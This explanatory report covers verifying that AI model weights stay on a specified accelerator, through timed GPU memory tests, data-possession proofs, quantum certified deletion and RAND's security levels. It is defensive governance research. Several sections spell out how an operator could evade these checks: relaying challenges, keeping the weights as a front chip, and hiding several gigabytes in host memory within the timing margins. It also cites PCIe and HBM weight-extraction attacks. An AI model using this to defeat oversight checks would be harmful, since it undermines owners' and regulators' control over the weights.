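# Verifying that a deployed model's weights stay on a specified accelerator

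## Model weights, the chips that run them, and why anyone would check

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file, a description of the model's structure and enough computing power can run the model, so the companies that train the most capable models keep the file secret and sell access to the model's output. They run these models on accelerators, specialised chips that today are mostly data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Many of those chips are in buildings owned by other companies.

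Verifying that a model's weights stay on a specified accelerator means collecting evidence, usually remotely, that the weights are in an approved chip's memory, that this chip is the one responding, and that the model runs on it. Candidate methods include timed memory tests, measurements that distinguish one chip from another, recomputation of the model's answers, and reports that a chip signs with a built-in key. These methods can show that the weights are present, but no ordinary check can show that nobody ever copied them.

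### The file and its size

A model starts training with more or less random weights, and the training algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training data well. The weights then stay fixed. To produce each new piece of text, the chip runs the user's input through many layers of arithmetic with the weights.

A model with 70 billion weights, also called parameters, takes up 140 GB when each weight is stored in two bytes, a common format. A data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory cannot hold it, but two can, with 20 GB left over for the working data that builds up during a conversation. If the operator rounds every weight to one byte, the file shrinks to 70 GB and fits on one GPU, usually with a small loss of quality. The rounded copy is a different file that behaves almost the same, so anyone checking whether a model is present has to decide which version counts.

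The most capable models are much larger. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, puts their size in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). A two-terabyte model would fill at least 25 chips of 80 GB each, so in practice "the chip" is often a rack of chips.

The file is worth stealing because it lets a thief skip nearly all the expense. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) to run an existing model. The thief also needs the architecture, which specifies how the layers fit together, but it contains little information and might be inferred from the structure of the weights.

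Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are a single, very large digital object. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's approach to the research know-how behind the weights and found that this know-how is generally not kept in one place. It is in code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of it away. Nobody can pass on two terabytes of weights in conversation, and it makes sense to ask which chip holds them.

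### From storage into the chip

The weights file begins on a disk or a storage server. When a service starts up, the host (the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to) reads the file into its own memory. It then sends the weights over PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its add-on hardware, to the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is very fast and sits right beside the processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights as staying in HBM for as long as the service runs. The chip reads them on every pass and never changes them. When a model spans several chips, a fast link such as Nvidia's NVLink connects the GPUs in a rack, and a data-centre network connects the racks.

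Each of these steps copies the file and leaves the original in place. Even an honest deployment therefore has at least two copies, one in storage and one in GPU memory, and perhaps the remains of a third on the host.

The route also gives an attacker several places to capture the weights. Jain and colleagues cite two earlier attacks. In Hermes, a passive observer on the PCIe link rebuilt a neural network without loss from the traffic alone. In TunnelS, a machine that took no part in serving the model but had driver-level access extracted the contents of HBM while the PCIe link was idle, and the model kept answering throughout. Serving software makes theft easier because it stores the weights in long, contiguous blocks of memory and reads them in a predictable order. CloakLM scrambles that layout so that a raw capture of memory is harder to reassemble. It is intended to make theft harder,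 but it does not promise secrecy, and its threat model excludes an attacker who has taken over the host's operating system. That exclusion matters here because the suspected party often runs the host.

### Who would want to know, and what

Four parties recur in this report. The model owner holds the rights to the weights. The operator runs the machines and makes the claims that need checking. A cloud customer pays the operator for computing. A regulator has attached conditions to a model or to a shipment of chips. The owner, customer and regulator would each ask the operator a different question, so one case for each follows.

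AI laboratories routinely serve their models from other companies' data centres. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists its main commercial models in its February 2026 risk report as available directly from the company and through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure. In such arrangements, according to Jain and colleagues, the model provider controls the serving software, and the cloud company controls the servers, the PCIe links and the connections between chips. The laboratory wants to know that its weights are on the machines it approved and that the cloud company's staff cannot access them.

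That worry has already caused a public argument. Anthropic's safety policy once listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would resist, and the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* interprets this as including such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Whether or not that interpretation is fair, Anthropic would need evidence from machines that other companies own to settle the matter, since tightening rules for its own employees would hardly be enough.

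A customer might rent eight GPUs of a specified type for a month to run a model that anyone may download. The operator could save money by supplying older chips or by quietly sharing each chip between two customers. This customer wants to know that it is getting the hardware in the contract and that its job is running on it. It doesn't care whether the weights are copied, because they are already public.

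Or suppose a state licenses a thousand chips for one university's data centre, or permits a ministry to run a restricted model at one site only. An inspector can visit and count the chips, but between visits the regulator wants to know that they are still in the building, that the model is running on them and that it isn't also running somewhere else. Governments usually get their information about AI from documents. Anthropic (2026), for example, proposed in June that developers publish a safety framework and regular risk reports. Such documents are useful, but the developer writes them, and a regulator can't use them to check what is in a particular chip's memory at a given moment. The state's case is also the hardest of the three, because the operator of a licensed site might have a government behind it and years to prepare, whereas a cloud company that cheats a customer risks its reputation.

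### Four ways to break the arrangement

There are at least four separate dangers here, and a check that detects one can be useless against another.

| What happens | The approved chip afterwards | Where evidence might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights and leaves the original | Same weights, same work, same place | Nowhere on that chip |
| The operator moves the running model to other hardware | Its memory no longer holds the weights | A test of the chip's memory |
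| The operator moves the chip itself | Weights and work can both continue | The chip's location |
| The operator keeps the chip as a front | In place, perhaps with the weights loaded, but with little real work to do | The chip's activity and the model's outputs |

When people talk about stealing weights, or exfiltration in security language, they usually mean copying them. TunnelS illustrates this. The victim's service kept running, and a check of whether the victim's chip still held the weights would have correctly confirmed that it did without detecting the theft.

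An operator can have an ordinary motive for moving the model. It might find cheaper chips in another hall, or want the approved ones for a better-paying customer. To move the weights, the operator copies them to the new chips and then, perhaps, deletes the originals. If it does delete them, a challenge to the old chip's memory should fail. The obvious way around this is a relay, in which the machine at the approved address passes the challenge to wherever the weights now are and returns the answer as its own. Much of the technical work on memory tests is about making the relay slow enough to notice.

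Tests of memory and identity are not much help when the chip itself is moved, because it is still the right chip and can still hold the right weights. But GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so somebody has to get the weight file to the new site and load it again. An owner who controls how the file is released therefore has some leverage over whoever holds a stolen or diverted chip. A regulator who licensed only the chips has no such leverage and must find out where they are.

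The front is the subtlest of the four. The approved chip stays in its rack with the weights in memory and answers every challenge correctly, while another cluster serves the customers. An operator might do this to serve more users than its licence allows, or to run a modified version of the model unobserved. Leaving a large accelerator idle is expensive, but a state that wanted to hide a much bigger installation could easily think it worth the cost. Because the chip can pass tests of memory, identity and location, a verifier also has to check whether its activity matches what running this model would produce, and whether the answers users receive could have come from the model on that chip.

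### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

Most public discussion of weight security uses the vocabulary of the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, information security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies, and identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. RAND included an attack if it could document real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on the attack thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. RAND says the vast majority of the attacks have been used in the real world.

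The list ranges from stolen passwords and unpatched software to armed break-ins, and includes bribery, planted job candidates and compromised suppliers. Several entries directly concern where the weights are: extra, less secure copies of the data; physical access to devices in other locations; eavesdropping on cables; and vendors with access to information. In two others, model extraction and model distillation, the attacker reconstructs or imitates the model from its outputs without touching the file, so no check on a chip's memory can detect them.

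RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Whom the system should probably stop | Some of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Access controls and logs, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts (OC2) | Weights on servers only; monitoring of copies across the company's network |
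| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees (OC3) | Central storage; staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

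Confidential computing, which first appears at SL4, is a hardware mode that shields a workload from the host and produces signed reports about what is running. The experts disagreed about much else but agreed strongly that it was the right next step, although in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production. RAND thought that no organisation could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

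The experts also scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, but these scores are rounded impressions, not measurements. The experts agreed about the lower levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The description of SL2 is therefore fairly firm, but SL4 is closer to an informed guess about what would work.

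RAND's security levels describe how hard it should be to take a model's weights, and they mostly cover what an AI company should do within its own systems. RAND does consider the case in which a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises, but a company that counts every copy on its own network (an SL2 measure) still has no way to count the copies held by that organisation. A security level also doesn't show whether the weights are still where they should be, which becomes more important to check as the defences look weaker.

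### What the laboratories say in 2026

The defences look limited, going by the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it protects the weights of its stronger models against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put three kinds of attacker out of scope: state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders.

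A few of the ten controls that Anthropic lists relate to the large size of model weights. One limits the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments, so that a large theft takes longer and is easier to spot. For example, a two-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) takes under half an hour to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. Other controls block anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter, require a second employee to approve access, and reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations.

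According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next report again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel attack chains, and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, met that standard. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar assessment from outside, putting the security of the frontier companies at roughly RAND's SL3. That may slightly overstate Anthropic's security, because SL3 is meant to hold against disgruntled employees, and the insiders whom Anthropic excludes are the ones who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the current version of the company's policy names the higher SL4 in its recommendations to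 the industry.

The other companies are harder to place on the scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but these recommendations don't show what security the company has in place. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its safety and security practices align with Californian and European law. It has since described raising the security standards of the environments where it trains and tests models, which took considerable time. That work largely addresses what its own models might do with network access, rather than weight theft. In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all claimed their security would keep extremists from stealing weights, but none made that claim about states.

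The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND counts at least one of these, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Since then, and up to early December 2026, no frontier laboratory has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights.

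The closest incident to a theft of model weights in 2026 happened at Anthropic in April. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to a limited group. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they had access to that model for about two weeks, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and no one accessed any weights. Containment was possible because the weights were not accessed, since a company can cancel a key but has no comparable way to disable a copy of the weights.

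The lack of a confirmed theft is perhaps only slightly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years. If a capable state had copied a laboratory's weights in 2025, the laboratory might well not know yet, and the chips serving the model would be working exactly as before.

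## What a check on one chip can prove about copies elsewhere

A verifier (the party that sends challenges and judges the answers) needs evidence for four separate claims before believing that a model's weights stay on a specified accelerator.

| Claim | Threat it would rule out | What the operator could still do if only this claim were true |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are present here | Moving the model away and deleting the original | Answer from a different chip in the same building |
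| This particular chip holds them | Substituting another chip; moving this one, if the verifier also measures where it is | Leave the chip idle as a front |
| The model is in use here | Keeping the chip as a front | Run a second copy somewhere else |
| The weights are nowhere else | Copying | Leave the only copy unused |

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that times how fast a GPU works through data in its own memory. By design, the test accepts an answer from any other GPU of the same model, so it gives evidence that data is on that type of chip, but not that it is on a particular one. A better test could narrow that gap, because presence, identity and use all involve something measurable at the chip, but exclusivity, meaning that no copies exist elsewhere, does not.

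### Why the chip's answers cannot reveal a copy

Suppose two operators run the same model on identical chips. Operator A has never copied the weights, while Operator B has copied them to a hard drive and put the drive in a safe. Copying the weights didn't change them, so B's chip holds the same bits as A's.

The verifier now asks each operator for a hash (a short digest that changes if any bit of the input changes) of a random selection of the weights, and allows 50 milliseconds for the answer. B passes the challenge to the original chip, which computes the same answer as A's chip in the same time, while the drive stays in the safe.

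If an operator runs the model on the specified chip but keeps a secret copy elsewhere, its replies have the same probability distribution as an honest operator's, including their timings. Any test must therefore accept both operators equally often, so it catches copying only as often as it raises a false alarm. A test that wrongly accuses one honest operator in a thousand will catch one copier in a thousand. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the whole exchange, even if the verifier chooses each question based on earlier answers. A verifier who initially thought there was a 10% chance of a secret copy should still think so after a million correct replies.

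Proof of deletion fails for the same reason. When a licence ends, a regulator might ask the operator to prove that it has erased the weights. But a deletion certificate for ordinary data can only show that the operator deleted one copy, as *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent copying either, although an encrypted copy is useless without the key.

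### What the argument assumes

The argument relies on the assumption that copying leaves no trace in the machine. Copying doesn't change the data, but it may leave traces in the surrounding hardware. Reading two terabytes takes time, uses bandwidth and power, and may create a log entry.

A sensor outside a GPU can detect when the GPU is used for prohibited training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the current in a wire from outside. A detector trained only on recordings of idling and ordinary inference (running a trained model) caught all 188 episodes of prohibited training that alternated with permitted inference. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, and the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

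Kimpson was trying to detect training, however, and copying may not involve the GPU at all. An operator can copy the stored weights while the accelerator runs as usual. The operator also usually controls the logs, and a sensor can't detect copies made before it was installed. The assumption therefore seems close to true when a verifier investigates after the fact.

The argument also covers only challenges to the chip. Someone watching the network might see the file leave, an owner might make copies useless, or a copy might turn up. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) describes a test for diffusion models, which commonly generate images. A judge with full access to two models decides whether one derives from the other, using data that the owner has kept secret. The test is designed to account for a thief retraining or trimming the stolen model. But because the judge needs the suspect model in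 hand, the test can disprove exclusivity only after someone finds a copy, and failing to find one proves very little.

### Quantum data and proofs of no intrusion

All of this depends on anyone being able to copy ordinary data perfectly. But by the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can duplicate an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. Broadbent and Islam (2019) used this in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* to make deletion provable. The holder of a quantum ciphertext can produce an ordinary string of bits proving that it can never read the message, even if the key leaks later. However, producing the string destroys the data, so this doesn't help an owner who wants the service to continue.

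*Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) starts from the same impossibility result for classical data and presents a quantum test. In it, a server with a quantum computer convinces a client with a classical computer that nobody has stolen usable information about the client's data. The test leaves the data intact, and the client can repeat it as often as it likes.

Goyal and Raizes define security through a game. The server receives the ciphertext and passes any number of tests. A hacker then breaks in, and the server's quantum state splits into a part that stays and a part that the hacker takes. The client runs one more test while the hacker, who now has the decryption key and unlimited computing power, tries to read the message. The attack succeeds only if the client accepts the test and the hacker reads the message. Goyal and Raizes prove that the chance of this is negligible,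 provided the server itself has only realistic computing power.

The construction masks the message with a random string z and hides z in a "coset state", a quantum superposition of all the bit strings in a secret set S + x. Here S is a subspace (a set of strings closed under addition), x shifts it, and the phases encode z. Measuring the state one way gives an element of S + x and destroys the information about z, while measuring it another way gives z, and hence the message. Nobody can split the state so that one party finds an element of S + x and another finds z. So if the server can show that it could still produce an element of S + x, no hacker can have z.

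The difficulty is to show this without performing the measurement, and the protocol manages it in three steps:

1. The client gets the server to prepare a second coset state, built on a larger subspace T that contains S. The server doesn't learn T or the shift x′, but the client knows both.
2. The server adds its stored state into the second one, measures the sum and sends the client the result, v.
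3. The client subtracts x′ from v and checks that the remainder lies in T + x.

Because T contains S, every element of S + x leads to the same distribution of results, so the measurement doesn't single one out and the stored state survives. The state's phases shift by an amount the client knows, and the client sends an encrypted correction. The security proof assumes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it.

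Only the party that encrypted the data can run this test, because checking the reply requires secret information. In February 2026, Kalai, Khurana and Raizes removed that restriction in *How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it*. In their version, the owner publishes part of the verification key and anyone can act as verifier. The server computes a deletion certificate without measuring it, proves to the verifier that a valid certificate exists, and then reverses the computation. The security depends on learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. A regulator would presumably prefer this version, because the regulator could run the test without relying on the model's owner.

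Neither scheme applies to weights on today's chips, because both need a server that can keep a quantum state intact for as long as the guarantee is meant to last, and GPU memory stores ordinary bits. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) lets the client upload data for certified deletion from an ordinary computer, but the server must still be quantum.

These quantum schemes protect a ciphertext in storage, but a GPU has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model. Decrypted weights are ordinary numbers that anyone with access can copy, and better quantum hardware wouldn't change that. An owner could save quantum memory by storing only a short decryption key in quantum form, but the GPU would still need the decrypted weights.

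### Possession, retrievability and location

Research on cloud storage began with an easier problem. A customer uploads a large file to a provider, deletes the local copy, and later wants to check that the provider still has it. Two groups published solutions in 2007.

In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007), the customer computes a small tag for each block of a file and stores the tags with the file. To run a check, the customer names some random blocks, and the storage provider combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof. If the provider has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, a check of 460 random blocks will detect it with more than 99% probability (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99). The number of blocks needed depends on the fraction corrupted and hardly at all on the file's size, so a check would take little work even for terabytes of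 weights.

In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski set the stricter goal that a provider who passes must be able to return the whole file. They first consider a simple scheme in which the customer hashes the file with a secret key, keeps the result, and later reveals the key and asks for the same hash. This works, but the provider must read the entire file for every check, and the customer must store a separate hash for each one. Their own scheme encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the rest. A provider that has damaged 20% of the file has about a one in five chance of getting each requested sentinel wrong, so it will almost certainly fail a check that requests a few hundred. An error-correcting code repairs damage too small for the sentinels to catch, and the encoded file is typically about 15% larger. For weights in use, the tags of Ateniese and colleagues look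 more practical, because a chip can't compute with a file full of encrypted blocks and sentinels.

With both methods, a correct answer shows that whoever replied can access the file, but not that the weights are on the specified accelerator. The provider could fetch the blocks from another continent or from an accomplice and still produce a valid proof. The methods are designed to catch a provider that has lost data, or deleted it to sell the same disk space twice. A provider that keeps the file and makes another copy still passes.

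*Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?* (Benson, Dowsley and Shacham, 2011) describes how to check that a provider keeps copies of files in several distant data centres, so that a flood or a power cut doesn't destroy them all. Its model correctly identified which site of Amazon's CloudFront network was serving content to test computers across the continental United States. But inferring location from network delay requires assumptions about collusion. If two data centres share a faster private link than the verifier allows for, the provider can answer for both from a single copy.

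*GoAT* (2021) criticises earlier location work for assumptions such as normal network connections between a provider's sites or verifiers close to the provider. It relies instead on "anchors", public servers that issue signed timestamps. The prover gets a timestamp from an anchor, commits to pieces of the file, and sends the result back for a second timestamp. If the two times are close together, somebody with the file is near the anchor, provided most of the anchors in the area are honest. In a trial of more than a week with ten anchors in the US and UK, this located files to within a radius of less than 1,000 km. That might be enough to distinguish London from New York, but not to identify a building. *Proofs of Data Residency* argues that network noise seriously hinders reliable location, and aims instead to show that a given server holds the whole file. Timed memory tests apply a similar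 idea to a GPU.

These methods can show that at least one copy exists, or at least one in each of three regions, but they can't rule out others, because an extra copy can only make the tests easier to pass. In a footnote, *GoAT* applies this distinction to data laws. Its method is enough where a country requires a copy to be stored locally, but where a country forbids sending the data abroad, a verifier would also need trusted hardware. By making assumptions about network speed, a verifier can detect an accomplice who helps answer challenges, because the relay takes time, but not one who holds a copy and never answers.

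### Partial substitutes for exclusivity

Since a verifier can't show that no copy of the weights exists, the practical options are to make copies useless, catch them as they leave, or keep them from running on any approved machine.

An owner can make copies useless by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. The number of encrypted copies then matters little, as long as the keys stay inside the chips and nobody took the file before the owner encrypted it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a strong form of such hardware, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can inspect and encrypt everything passing in or out. The verifier then has to trust the enclosure instead of the operator.

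Catching copies on the way out requires monitoring or limiting what leaves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests reducing the amount of information that can leave a data centre and using on-site staff who have little outside contact. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an operator can encode a model in outputs that look harmless, which makes the traffic hard to inspect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses weights hidden in a model's answers, but assumes that nobody carries off a server or uses a side channel. Monitoring must also begin before the first opportunity to copy, so starting it after a model has been in service for a year is too late.

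The remaining option is to account for all the memory in which a copy could run. If 70 GB of weights sit on an 80 GB chip, a verifier can fill most of the remaining 10 GB with random data, which the operator can't compress, and demand fast answers that depend on that data. Monfared and colleagues use random data in this way to detect when an operator has secretly freed GPU memory for another use. The verifier would have to challenge every chip on the site at about the same time, because otherwise the operator could move a second copy from chip to chip. The model would also have less memory for its users' conversations during the check.

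*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes accounting for computing time instead. Chips would issue signed certificates for the work they do, and an operator with a known number of chips, all supposedly busy, could explain its total computing time only by disclosing every certificate. Both kinds of accounting depend on a complete list of chips. Neither can detect a copy of the weights on a hard drive in a safe, but they can make it difficult to run that copy on any listed chip.

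## Testing whether the weights are in the chip's own memory

A residency test relies on the fact that a GPU reads its own memory many times faster than it can read anything outside it. The verifier sends a challenge that requires reading through a large amount of data, and times the response. A correct response that arrives in time suggests that the data was in the GPU's memory when the challenge arrived. If the response is correct but late, the machine probably had to fetch the data from somewhere slower.

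Monfared and colleagues built and timed such a test on an H100, a common Nvidia data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used random filler as the data, and using the same method on a model's weights raises several problems that didn't arise in their experiment.

### How the test works

The verifier first loads a large block of random data, which Monfared and colleagues call CHAL, into the GPU's memory. The data has to be random because an operator could compress anything with a pattern in it, or regenerate it from a short formula, and so appear to store more than it does. Each check then goes as follows:

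1. After a random wait, the verifier sends a batch of nonces (random numbers that it uses only once). The network card writes them directly into GPU memory, bypassing the host's processor, which keeps the delay small.
2. The GPU makes a pass over CHAL and mixes in the nonces with a fast hash function called BLAKE2b.
3. The GPU runs many copies of Argon2id in parallel. This is a hash function for passwords whose designers made it deliberately hungry for memory. Where each copy reads next depends on what it has just read.
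4. The GPU joins the results, hashes them down to one short digest and sends that back.
5. The verifier compares the digest with the one it expects and checks how long the reply took.

Because the nonces are fresh, the operator can't work out answers in advance. It is also hard to keep CHAL in host memory and send each piece just before the GPU needs it, because nobody knows which piece comes next until the previous one has arrived. But thousands of copies run side by side, so some can work while others wait for data. The test therefore mostly measures bandwidth, the amount of data the GPU can get per second, and depends much less on how long any single read takes.

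Monfared and colleagues recorded both the total time for the exchange and the time the GPU spent computing. A dishonest operator could make its machine report any computing time, so a verifier would have to rely on its own clock.

### What happened on the H100

Monfared and colleagues took 550 measurements with CHAL filling 60 GB, three quarters of the chip's memory. In the "hot" runs the data was in GPU memory. In the "cold" runs it was in host memory, which the GPU could read over PCIe. Reply times differed by more than 350 milliseconds between the two, a gap they call "trivial to distinguish". They could still tell hot from cold when they accessed the data shortly before the challenge, which speeds up the reply.

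They then ran language models on the same GPU. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, has 72 billion weights and needs 36 GB even at half a byte per weight. CHAL left only 20 GB free, so part of it spilled into host memory and the replies came back visibly later.

An operator could instead pin CHAL in the chip's memory and move part of the model to host memory, but the model would then run much more slowly. If 16 of its 36 GB were in host memory, each pass through the weights would take at least 250 ms over PCIe, compared with about 11 ms if everything were on the chip. Monfared and colleagues describe this slowdown as a built-in deterrent. It would be less of a deterrent to an operator who can tolerate the delay, because one slow pass can serve many users at once.

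In ten-minute runs with a language model continuously active, challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes added negligible power use and hardly reduced the number of tokens per second. The main limitation is memory use, because CHAL must fill most of the chip's memory for the test to be sensitive. A chip serving a 70 GB model has no room for 60 GB of filler. The published form of the test therefore suits a chip that should be nearly idle better than one that should be serving a large model.

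Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that they set no time limit for passing and give no rates of false alarms or misses. Their measurements support only a rough bound on the false alarm rate. Even if all 550 replies had come from honest runs and none had been late, the true rate of late replies could still be as high as about 0.5%, using the standard 95% bound of three divided by the number of trials. At one check a minute, that would mean up to eight false alarms a day for each chip.

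Repeating each failed check and counting only double failures would reduce false alarms to about one every three weeks if the delays were independent. They might not be, because network congestion tends to last. The repeat would also have to follow within a fraction of a second, because an operator could load 60 GB back from host memory in about a second and then pass.

### How much time the wrong memory costs

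Dividing the amount of data by the speed of the connection gives the shortest possible reading time. For 60 GB, at peak speeds:

| Where the data is | Peak speed | Time to read 60 GB once |
|---|---|---|
| The H100's own memory | 3,350 GB/s | 18 ms |
| Host memory or a neighbouring GPU, over a 450 GB/s link | 450 GB/s | 133 ms |
| Host memory, over PCIe 5.0 | 64 GB/s | 938 ms |
| Another server, over a 400-gigabit network | 50 GB/s | 1,200 ms |

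By these figures, the gap between GPU memory and host memory over PCIe should be about 920 ms, well above the 350 ms that Monfared and colleagues give as a minimum. Real connections run below their peak speed and scattered reads slow them further, which should widen the gap. So either the actual gap was much larger than 350 ms, or the hash read only part of CHAL. At 64 GB/s, 350 ms is enough to move about 22 GB.

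It matters which explanation is right because if every challenge read the same 22 GB, an operator could keep only that part on the chip and use the other 38 GB for something else. To prevent this, each challenge should read all the data or a new random part of it.

When a challenge does cover everything, the delay grows with the amount of missing data. Moving 6 GB to host memory would delay the response by up to 94 ms. The operator can hide a smaller amount by fetching it while the GPU reads the rest. In the 18 ms that an honest GPU needs, PCIe can deliver about 1.2 GB, so up to that much could be missing without delay. If the verifier allows another 10 ms for network noise, the figure rises to 1.8 GB.

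Faster links make this worse. Nvidia's Grace Hopper joins a CPU and a GPU with a link that carries about 450 GB/s in each direction, and NVLink connects neighbouring H100s at the same speed. With these links, the predicted gap falls to about 115 ms. If the measured gap of 350 ms shrank in proportion, it would be about 45 ms. A verifier in the same building could easily detect a 45 ms gap, but one working over the public internet, where delays can vary by tens of milliseconds, would probably need many repeated checks. The amount an operator can hide also grows to about 8 GB, or 13 GB with the 10 ms allowance.

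The hash must also require so little computation that memory bandwidth limits its speed. If the arithmetic took 100 ms on a GPU with all the data in its own memory, a 450 GB/s link could bring in 45 of the 60 GB in that time, and the test would show very little about where the weights are stored.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) groups memory into "response-time domains", sets of locations that the verifier can't distinguish by timing. A single read from a server's own main memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the same data from another server adds a round trip of one or two microseconds. On a carefully tuned connection, this extra time is about ten times the timing noise from the network card.

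The verifier needs a probe right beside the server to detect such a small difference, and may need one per server, which would be expensive. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. The bulk test of Monfared and colleagues needs less precision because it adds up the differences over billions of bytes until they are detectable across an ordinary cloud network.

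All these calculations assume that the approved GPU does the hashing and the data travels to it. Relaying the hashing to another chip that already has the data takes almost no bandwidth.

### Using the weights instead of filler

Because Monfared and colleagues tested only filler, how the method would work with weights is a matter of reasoning, with no measurements behind it.

The weights are already in GPU memory and don't change while the model runs, so the GPU can hash them in place. Reading 70 GB of weights takes about 21 ms, roughly as long as the chip takes to read them for one step of output. Hashing them at that speed once a minute would take about 0.035% of the chip's time, or about 0.35% if the hash ran ten times slower.

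It is harder for the verifier to know the right answer for weights than for filler, which the verifier generated itself. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can compute the expected digest in advance, which would suit an owner checking on a cloud company. But a regulator would need the owner to hand over all the weights, and someone could steal the regulator's copy too.

The owner could instead prepare a list of nonces with their correct digests and give the regulator only the list. One check a minute for a year requires 525,600 pairs, which take up about 25 MB at 48 bytes each. If computing each digest takes a second, one GPU can prepare the list in six days. But each pair works only once, and anyone who obtains the list can pass the test without the weights. The method also fails when the owner and the operator are the same company, since that company would both choose the nonces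 and compute the correct digests.

Another option is a commitment, a short digest that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The usual kind is a hash tree, where each digest covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole file. The chip returns randomly chosen blocks of weights along with the digests that connect them to the top, and the verifier needs only the 32-byte top digest to check them.

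But every check would then reveal some of the weights. If each check returned 460 blocks of 4 KB, a regulator checking once a minute would receive about 1 TB in a year and would have practically all of a 140 GB model. Smaller blocks would slow this leak but not stop it.

The verifier could avoid the leak by requiring the chip to return only a digest by the deadline. The digest would commit the operator to an answer, which the operator would later prove correct. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in principle do this, but such proofs are slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, and proving a hash over 60 GB might well take much longer.

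Cankaya prefers to check records of AI work by having the operator open a random sample inside an isolated facility. Computers there that the two sides and a third party each trust would check one another's results. The same facility could recompute a few of the memory digests, and the regulator would learn only whether they matched.

When a model spans many GPUs, each one holds only a slice of the weights. The verifier needs a map of where each slice is stored and the correct response to a challenge on it. Serving software can divide the same matrix by rows on one cluster and by columns on another, so the map must also specify the order in which each GPU reads the numbers. The verifier should challenge all the GPUs at nearly the same time, or one could fetch a missing slice from another.

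A test that requires every weight to be on the chip could wrongly flag honest operators. Some very large models use only a few of their parts for any given token, and an operator may keep the rarely used parts in host memory to need fewer GPUs. That operator would fail the test unless the verifier had approved the arrangement beforehand.

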